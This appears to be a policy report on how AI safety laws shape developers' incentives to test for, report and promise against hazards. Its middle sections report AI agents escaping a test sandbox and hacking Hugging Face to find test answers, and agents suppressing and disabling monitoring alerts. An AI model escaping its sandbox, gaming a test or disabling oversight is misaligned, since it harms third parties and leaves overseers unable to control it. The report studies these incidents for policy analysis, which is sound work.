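| Duty to report findings | $4 million | 10% × $1 million − $200,000 = −$100,000 | $0 | Skip |
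| Duty to report findings, and a possible penalty for not testing | $4 million | −$100,000 | 3% × $5 million = $150,000 | Test |

The company stops testing if a finding would cost it more than $3 million. If fixing the hazard would spare the public $50 million in harm, each skipped test costs the public $5 million on average. A heavier fine for concealing findings would not make the company resume testing, because without a test it has no findings to conceal.

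Reports also help people outside the company, so the duty can reduce total harm even if some companies stop testing. Suppose 100 companies would each run this test without the duty and find 10 hazards between them. If the duty leads 20 of them to stop, about two hazards go unfound, while the other 80 report eight. The duty breaks even if, on average, every four reports prevent one similar hazard elsewhere.

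### Prodigy's moderators

American law once exposed online services to more liability if they reviewed what their users wrote. In 1991 a federal court dismissed a libel claim against CompuServe, which did not review the material in question. Its competitor Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, filtered offensive words and had volunteers who could delete posts. In October 1994 an anonymous Prodigy user posted that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud, and the brokerage sued Prodigy for libel. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher, legally responsible for posts it had not read.

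A service could therefore lower its legal risk by not moderating at all. Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher of its users' posts and protects services that remove material in good faith. In their report on the final bill, lawmakers wrote that one purpose of the section was to overrule the Prodigy decision.

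A federal appeals court described the incentive not to look in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). If services became liable once they knew about a defamatory post, the court reasoned, screening posts would increase their knowledge and therefore their liability. It held that Section 230 protects a service even after it receives a complaint. Congress thus removed almost all the liability that comes from knowing, for this kind of claim, but the same protection covers a service that ignores complaints.

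The Prodigy decision is good evidence that a court can hold a service liable because it checked what users posted. People argued that this liability would discourage moderation, but Congress acted within nine months of the decision, and nobody appears to have measured whether services moderated less in the meantime.

### Untested chemicals and unwritten reports

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a similar incentive in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Someone who sues over a cancer must usually prove that the product can cause it, and the claim is likely to fail if nobody has studied the product's long-term effects. The manufacturer is often the only party with a reason to study those effects early, but a study it funds may become the main evidence against it.

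The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency promptly if they learned that a chemical might pose a substantial risk, but it generally did not require them to test a new chemical before selling it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15 percent of companies' notices about new chemicals included health or safety test data. The low share fits Wagner's account but does not prove it, because tests are expensive and companies might have skipped them even with no fear of lawsuits.

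Wagner wanted courts to penalize manufacturers for staying ignorant of hazards. A manufacturer that had not done basic safety testing would have to prove that its product did not cause a plaintiff's injury, which works like the penalty in the last row of the table.

There is better evidence on how companies investigate data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people who work on breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. A company that has been hacked often hires investigators through a law firm, hoping legal privilege will keep their findings out of court. This does not always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs the security firm Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 breach.

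The interviewees said lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who at the client could see the findings. Lawyers increasingly asked investigators not to write a final report. They also frequently refused to give insurers and regulators anything in writing. The researchers concluded that companies learned less from their breaches as a result.

The study documented the reaction, but it inferred the harm without comparing later breaches at companies that had a written report with those at companies that had none. The lawyers were also mainly worried about private lawsuits, which would still exist without a duty to notify a regulator.

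These companies still investigated, since they had to get the intruder out, but they put less in writing. AI developers might well do the same. They would keep testing, because they need the results to build a product that works, but record less of what they found. Engineers could still fix problems they heard about in meetings, but colleagues who joined later would have no record of them.

### The Hugging Face hack

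In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers, using stolen credentials and other methods.

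Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI that November, said the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

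That delay matters for any reporting law. California's deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois would cover a company that had evidence in its logs but did not conclude that an incident had occurred, though neither wording covers a company that kept no logs.

### Why California did not require a report

The wording of SB 53 suggests why California put the hack below its reporting threshold. Nobody was injured, so only the clause on models that deceive their developers could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the hack met all three of its conditions:

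- The agents must have used deception. They got around their restrictions, but early public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
- The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.
- The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

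A developer has to answer these questions before it knows whether the law requires a report, and answering them may take a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this information.

A later discovery looked more like deception. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The law would still require a report only if the agents had used deception and the incident had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

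Under the narrow definition, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a test, with no one harmed, usually has nothing to report, so the incident clause does little to discourage testing. However, the state may hear nothing about a serious near miss. A broader definition would give the state more information but would also give developers more reason not to test.

SB 53 requires developers to submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for the assessments, so these summaries depend more directly on whether a developer looks for hazards. Arnold and Llerena argue that this kind of rule rewards a company for skipping assessments or making them less rigorous. A developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, which limits the problem somewhat, but the developer decides how much testing the framework promises.

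SB 53 relies on companies to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote. A developer that tested less could comply with the law and still leave the state with little evidence. This would be a serious weakness if developers took advantage of it.

Arnold and Llerena want lawmakers to set minimum requirements for assessments and to let companies submit some information in anonymous, aggregated form, much as aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. They also favor regular reports over reports tied to releases, so that developers don't rush their assessments to meet a launch date.

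### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

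The monitoring duty is the most important part because, under the current law, a developer that doesn't watch its models during a test may never discover an incident, in which case the reporting deadline never starts. If the law required monitoring, failing to watch would itself be a violation. The word "could" would also make some near misses reportable, although the definition excludes attacks on the developer's own systems.

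Monitoring takes time and labor. OpenAI said that its new safeguards for training and testing had taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In the formula, such safeguards raise *T*, the cost of the test. If the law required these safeguards only for tests of dangerous abilities, but did not require the tests themselves, some developers would run fewer tests.

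### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU's AI Act goes further in requiring developers to look for hazards. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also track and report serious incidents. A provider therefore could not lawfully avoid the reporting duty by choosing not to test.

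It is less clear which incidents the provider must report. The act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

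This list does not clearly cover a break-in at another company, although Herbosch considered the Hugging Face hack reportable. One could argue that stolen data counts as serious harm to property, or that exposing personal data breaches the right to data protection, but both arguments are weaker if the intruder took only the answers to a test. The definition also refers to an AI system, while Article 55 regulates models, so a provider could dispute whether it covers an unreleased model under test.

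The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific. It gives providers five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including cases where the model copies its own weights out of the company. But because the code is voluntary, it cannot settle what the act means.

If providers are unsure what the definition covers, cautious ones may report too much, just as bakers and manufacturers over-labeled their products. Less cautious providers may avoid writing down details that would show they have to report.

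### What happened after the companies disclosed incidents

OpenAI's announcement quickly drew legal demands. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding transparency about the hack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the hack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

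The states also demanded that OpenAI at least temporarily stop the testing that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Although skipping a safety test normally leaves a hazard undiscovered, this test had caused the harm, so pausing it until OpenAI had a stronger sandbox could have made the public safer.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic also reported four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It reviewed these cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). On October 8, it told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department did not process any of them.

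The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded the next day by announcing that AI companies must report and remedy such incidents, but its statement did not specify any penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. By itself, a duty with no penalty gives a company little added reason to avoid finding hazards, though the company might still expect unfriendly attention if it reported one.

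On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, became public the next day (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic had told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

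The order of events does not show that Anthropic's disclosures caused the FTC's inquiry, though a company watching these events could conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. The inquiry was already under way when the subpoenas went out, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). The agency may have been responding to the hacks themselves, which the victims could have made public, as Hugging Face did. It also asked about marketing and privacy, topics well beyond the incidents, and Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

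The sequence also does not show that companies now look for or disclose fewer problems. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in late September, after the states' demands but before the FTC's subpoenas became public. In November, weeks after its subpoena, OpenAI published a research report that found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

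The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give state investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. Even if the allegation is true, a company can withhold details from a likely opponent in court and still keep testing. To detect whether developers had stopped testing, researchers would need to know how many tests they ran before and after the subpoenas, and developers don't publish those figures.

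### What ignorance costs a company

California is suing OpenAI both for what it knew and for what it failed to notice. Boone reported that the attorney general used OpenAI's own October and November publications against it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the hack that its agents had escaped. A company that had tested less would have given the state fewer documents to quote but would have been easier to accuse of negligence.

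Courts have long held firms liable for failing to learn about hazards they could have discovered. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), another federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the standard of an expert in their field, which included a duty to test their products. In the table's terms, both decisions penalize firms for skipping the test.

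Negligence liability depends on whether a victim can trace the harm to the company. Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days, and OpenAI then identified its own models as the cause. If a model instead gave someone a small amount of useful advice on making a weapon, investigators might never trace the harm to the model, and victims would face the problem of proof that Wagner describes. Negligence law therefore gives developers more reason to test for hacking than for harms that are hard to trace.

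Customers also give firms a reason to look for hazards that would make the product worse. A bank that buys an AI agent doesn't want one that cheats on its tasks or breaks into other companies' computers, so a developer gains sales by finding and fixing such behavior. The bank has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

Insurers could charge more to companies that don't test, but their record with data breaches is not encouraging. Schwarcz and colleagues found that cyber insurers often steered clients to the lawyers who then limited what was put in writing, and that the insurers struggled to get written findings.

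A company cannot easily hide hazards from its employees, because engineers see a model's odd behavior in their work even when nobody has ordered a formal assessment. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, so a manager who cancels a test because of what it might show risks being reported. But employees can report only what they have seen, and without the test they may have only a suspicion.

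## Do companies weaken their safety promises once the law enforces them?

Companies have a reason to weaken their safety promises once the law enforces them, but nobody has shown that a law caused them to do so. In February 2026, eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic made the clearest retreat by dropping its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. But Anthropic blamed competition and a lack of regulation, and developers had begun loosening their promises before the governor signed the law.

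### Why a precise promise is riskier than a vague one

SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025), so each developer largely decides what counts as a violation.

Suppose a developer can promise either "at least 14 days of outside testing" or "adequate outside testing" before each release. In one year out of ten, a rival's launch makes an early release worth $20 million, and the developer releases its model after three days of testing. The state would have a 90 percent chance of winning a case over the precise promise and 10 percent over the vague one. These figures are invented.

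| Promise | Expected yearly fine, $1 million maximum | Expected yearly fine, $10 million maximum |
|---|---|---|
| "At least 14 days" | 10% × 90% × $1 million = $90,000 | $900,000 |
| "Adequate" | 10% × 10% × $1 million = $10,000 | $100,000 |

Suppose the precise promise also brings in $200,000 a year from cautious customers. With the lower fine, it costs only $80,000 more than the vague promise, so the developer makes it. With the higher fine, it costs $800,000 more, so the developer switches to "adequate". A heavier fine can therefore lead to a vaguer promise, unless it is large enough to make the developer wait the full 14 days, which in this example means more than about $22 million.

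California's legislators cut the bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million while considering it, according to the Assembly's analysis. They also exempted misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. By the example's logic, the smaller fine gives developers less reason to make their promises vague, but also less reason to keep them.

Companies also face legal risk from laws other than SB 53. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. Consumer-protection laws generally forbid companies to deceive their customers, and a lawyer can compare a specific promise with what the company did. Voluntary promises therefore carried some legal risk even before SB 53.

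Publication, however, gives companies a reason to keep their promises specific. If three developers promise 14 days of testing and a fourth promises "adequate" testing, customers and journalists can see the difference. This pressure weakens if all the developers become vague together.

A developer can also rewrite an inconvenient promise instead of breaking it. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The public then learns of the change, but the state has no broken promise to penalize. A developer can't delete everything, because the law requires frameworks to cover certain topics. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, according to the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote.

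Weaker promises do not necessarily mean more harm. Suppose a voluntary promise would cut risk by 10 units if kept, but the company keeps it only half the time, for an average cut of 5. If the law leads the company to promise a cut of 6 and it keeps that promise 95 percent of the time, the average cut rises to 5.7. At that rate, the law increases risk only if the promised cut falls below about 5.3. To show that a law increased risk, researchers would need to know how well companies kept their promises before the law as well as how the wording changed.

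### How the frameworks changed

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and several important changes to the frameworks came earlier.

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders |
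| September 2025, a week before the signing | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation as a risk and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments |
| February 2026, with the law in force | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause development on its own |

Anthropic made its May 2025 change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. It therefore rewrote the promise shortly before having to keep it, when no state law was in force to punish a breach. Developers could have been preparing for laws they expected, since California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. But competition and practical difficulty are enough to explain these changes, and Google DeepMind's framework became broader over the same period.

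The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. It committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. PC Gamer quotes the company describing this as a requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

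Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

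Anthropic said it was giving up the pause commitment partly because the law did not bind its rivals to anything similar, which is nearly the opposite of a complaint about enforcement. The structure of its documents supports this explanation, though a company worried about fines might also prefer to give it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic (2026) again called the policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0. If SB 53 covers only the compliance document, Anthropic could never have been fined under that law for breaking the pause commitment, and dropping it did little to reduce the company's legal risk.

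A developer that keeps two documents can also put its ambitious promises in the voluntary one and its modest promises in the one the state enforces. Readers who see both may give the developer credit for promises that SB 53 does not make it keep. No developer has said that it splits its promises for this reason, so the concern is theoretical.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments with the February change. In a second post on the policy, he wrote that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment".

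Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. The August 2026 report disclosed a serious lapse. Anthropic had left its filters against chemical and biological weapons off for contractors for eleven months, during which they held 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of the reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose. The company had replaced a promise about what it would do with one about what it would tell people, which is easier to keep but does not stop a dangerous model.

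Anthropic has also been rewriting the policy more often. It issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025. Its online list of versions includes four more between February and May 2026, and another followed in July. The company publishes marked-up comparisons for most revisions, so outsiders can usually check whether a change weakened a promise or only clarified it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

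In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release, according to Fortune (2026).

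OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

The ambiguity helped OpenAI, whether or not anyone intended it, because a framework that plainly required the safeguards for every high-risk model would have left the company with little defense. The dispute also shows how enforcement can punish caution. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but was treating it as though it did. If a cautious classification brings duties that a company can be fined for missing,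 the company has more reason to wait for definitive evidence before classifying its next model that way. So far this is only an argument about incentives, since one disputed release cannot show that OpenAI or anyone else has become less cautious.

### German banks and their own risk models

Banking offers better evidence of what companies do when the law relies on their own assessments. Regulators require banks to fund part of each loan with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses do not fall on depositors or taxpayers. The required amount used to depend on broad categories of loan. The Basel II reforms, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own statistical model to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Supervisors had to approve the model, and a higher estimate meant the bank had to hold more capital.

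A low estimate of default risk saves a bank money. If a €100 million corporate loan has 2.5 years to run and the bank would lose 45 percent of it in a default, the standard Basel II formula requires about €9.2 million of capital at a 2 percent yearly chance of default. At a 1 percent chance, it requires about €7.4 million. A bank that reports 1 percent when the true figure is 2 percent therefore cuts its required capital by about a fifth.

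German banks moved their loans to a new model-based system in stages, which let Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compare loans under the new rules with loans still under the old ones in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). They found that the banks' estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than the others, yet banks held less capital against them.

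A model built in good faith from data on good years could have missed the losses of the 2008 financial crisis, but the banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the new system. This suggests that their loan officers knew about risks that the official estimates left out. The researchers concluded that the reform had increased the banks' credit risk, contrary to its purpose. This is one of the best-documented possible cases of a perverse response, although they measured defaults and capital rather than bank failures.

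AI developers have a less direct incentive to underestimate risk than the German banks had, but they also face weaker checks. A bank gained from a lower estimate through a fixed formula, and SB 53 has no such formula. A developer still gains if a low assessment lets it release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards. Supervisors approved the banks' models in advance, whereas California approves no framework in advance. Researchers could also compare thousands of the banks' predictions with actual defaults, but catastrophes are too rare to show whether a developer's estimate was too low.

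### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published an outside check on one such assessment. Anthropic had written in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its work considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, which METR also read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

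The number 2 mattered because Anthropic had written it into its own policy. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

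In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's own estimate was also uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. A combined index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. With ranges this wide, a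 company can choose a defensible number on either side of its threshold. Nothing suggests that fear of SB 53 influenced Anthropic's wording, which the law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably have protected.

METR had far more access than outsiders usually get. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, though it supplied free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

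METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said many of the conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

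Earlier reviewers had less information to work with. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the same report's section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

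The reviewers caught that mistake because they had more than the public report. Outsiders also could not tell from that report how close Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was to 2.

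## What happens when a safety rule binds only one company in the supply chain?

If a rule sets a minimum safety level only for the company that sells a finished AI product, the developer of the underlying model may leave the safety work to that company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the product can then be less safe than it would be with no rule. Nobody has observed this among AI companies. The closest observed parallel comes from liability law, which appears to have led American firms to move hazardous work to small companies that could not pay damages.

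### A game between two companies

Suppose a company sells software that summarizes doctors' notes. It would probably start with a general-purpose model from a large developer and adapt it. Both companies can spend money on safety. The developer can train the model more carefully and build in safeguards, and the software company can test the product on clinical notes and have people review its output. Benjamin Laufer uses this example in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*

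Laufer and his coauthors represent the relationship as a game with five steps:

1. A regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, the downstream company or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to supply and pays for it.
4. The downstream company adds more safety or walks away, in which case neither company earns anything.
5. The companies sell the product and split the revenue as agreed.

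In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to it, because customers pay more for a safer product. If the developer supplies *g* and the finished product reaches *s*, the payoffs are:

**developer: δ × r × s − c₀ × g²**

**downstream company: (1 − δ) × r × s − c₁ × (s − g)²**

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and *c₀* and *c₁* are coefficients that determine how expensive safety is for each company. Because costs rise with the square of the effort, sharing the work is cheaper. If both coefficients are 1, one company working alone would pay 0.25 to reach a safety level of 0.50, while two companies supplying half each would pay 0.125 in total.

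Suppose *r* is also 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, each company gains 0.5 in revenue for every unit of safety it adds, so it stops at 0.25, beyond which more safety would cost more than it brings in. The product's safety reaches 0.50, and each company earns a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

### Why a weak floor can lower safety

Suppose the regulator requires the downstream company to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.38. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule still changes what happens if the developer supplies no safety.

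If the developer invests nothing in safety and there is no rule, the downstream company still adds only 0.25, and the developer earns 0.125. With the rule, the downstream company has to reach 0.38 on its own before it can sell. The developer then earns half of that, 0.19, at no cost. This is slightly more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing, so it stops investing in safety. The downstream company's profit falls to 0.19 − 0.1444 = 0.0456, which is still better than not selling. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

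The table compares this floor with several others in the same game.

| Rule | Developer supplies | Downstream company adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream floor of 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
| Downstream floor of 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Upstream floor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
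| Floors of 0.1 upstream and 0.4 downstream | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Floors of 0.5 upstream and 1.0 downstream | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A downstream safety floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue by cutting back on safety than it would save. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 make the product less safe. The loss is greatest just above 0.375, at about a quarter of the product's safety, and falls to zero as the floor approaches 0.50.

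Laufer and colleagues proved that some downstream floor below the unregulated safety level makes the product less safe in any game with one safety number and quadratic costs, as long as each company gets some of the revenue. A floor just under the unregulated level costs the developer almost no revenue but lets it cut its safety spending substantially. They also proved that a floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, because any product that meets it is at least as safe as before. Such a floor can still drive the product off the market. In the example, the companies give up if the downstream floor exceeds 2.0.

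The range of floors that backfire depends on how the companies split the revenue. If the developer gets 20 percent, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire. If it gets 80 percent, the range widens to about 0.30 to 0.50, because the developer was doing most of the safety work and has more to cut.

In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues extended the theorem to companies that invest in both safety and performance. A floor can backfire whenever both companies would have invested in both without a rule. If they would have invested only in performance, a floor cannot backfire, because there is no safety investment to reduce. The researchers also let the companies bargain over the revenue split after learning the rule, and some floors still backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried.

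The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on July 20, 2026, and the technology site Gizmodo covered it the next day (Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*). The headline is broader than the theorem. In the game, many weak floors have no effect, and a floor that binds only the developer never backfires.

### Floors for both companies

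With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn more than with no rule. They could not have reached this result through an informal promise. If the developer supplied 0.5 voluntarily, the downstream company would do best by adding only 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it gets by supplying 0.25, so it would not go first. With the rule, each company can count on the other to do its part.

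Binding both companies is not enough if the minimum safety levels are too low. With a minimum of 0.1 for the developer and 0.4 for the company downstream, the developer does only what is required and the product's safety ends up at 0.40. A rule could therefore backfire even if it includes a token duty on developers.

A strict safety minimum for the downstream company alone can also bring safety to 1.0, but it leaves that company with no profit. The developer supplies just enough safety to keep the downstream company in the deal and earns 0.41, compared with 0.25 when the law binds both. A developer that cared only about money would therefore prefer strict rules for its customers alone to rules that also covered its own work. This result follows from the game's assumptions and is not evidence of how any AI company lobbies.

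### How much depends on the assumptions?

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled the same supply chain differently and found no backfiring. One developer serves several competing companies, and the chance of an accident falls as they collect more data for safety training. Without regulation, the developer may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. A minimum safety level for either the developer or the companies it serves raises investment, though a strict one could slow adoption or make the developer leave the market.

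Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues using a simplified cost function and not modeling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events may also matter. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the price after the developer chooses its level of safety, so a less safe model can bring a lower price. In the Laufer game, they fix the split beforehand, and the developer keeps its share even if it supplies no safety.

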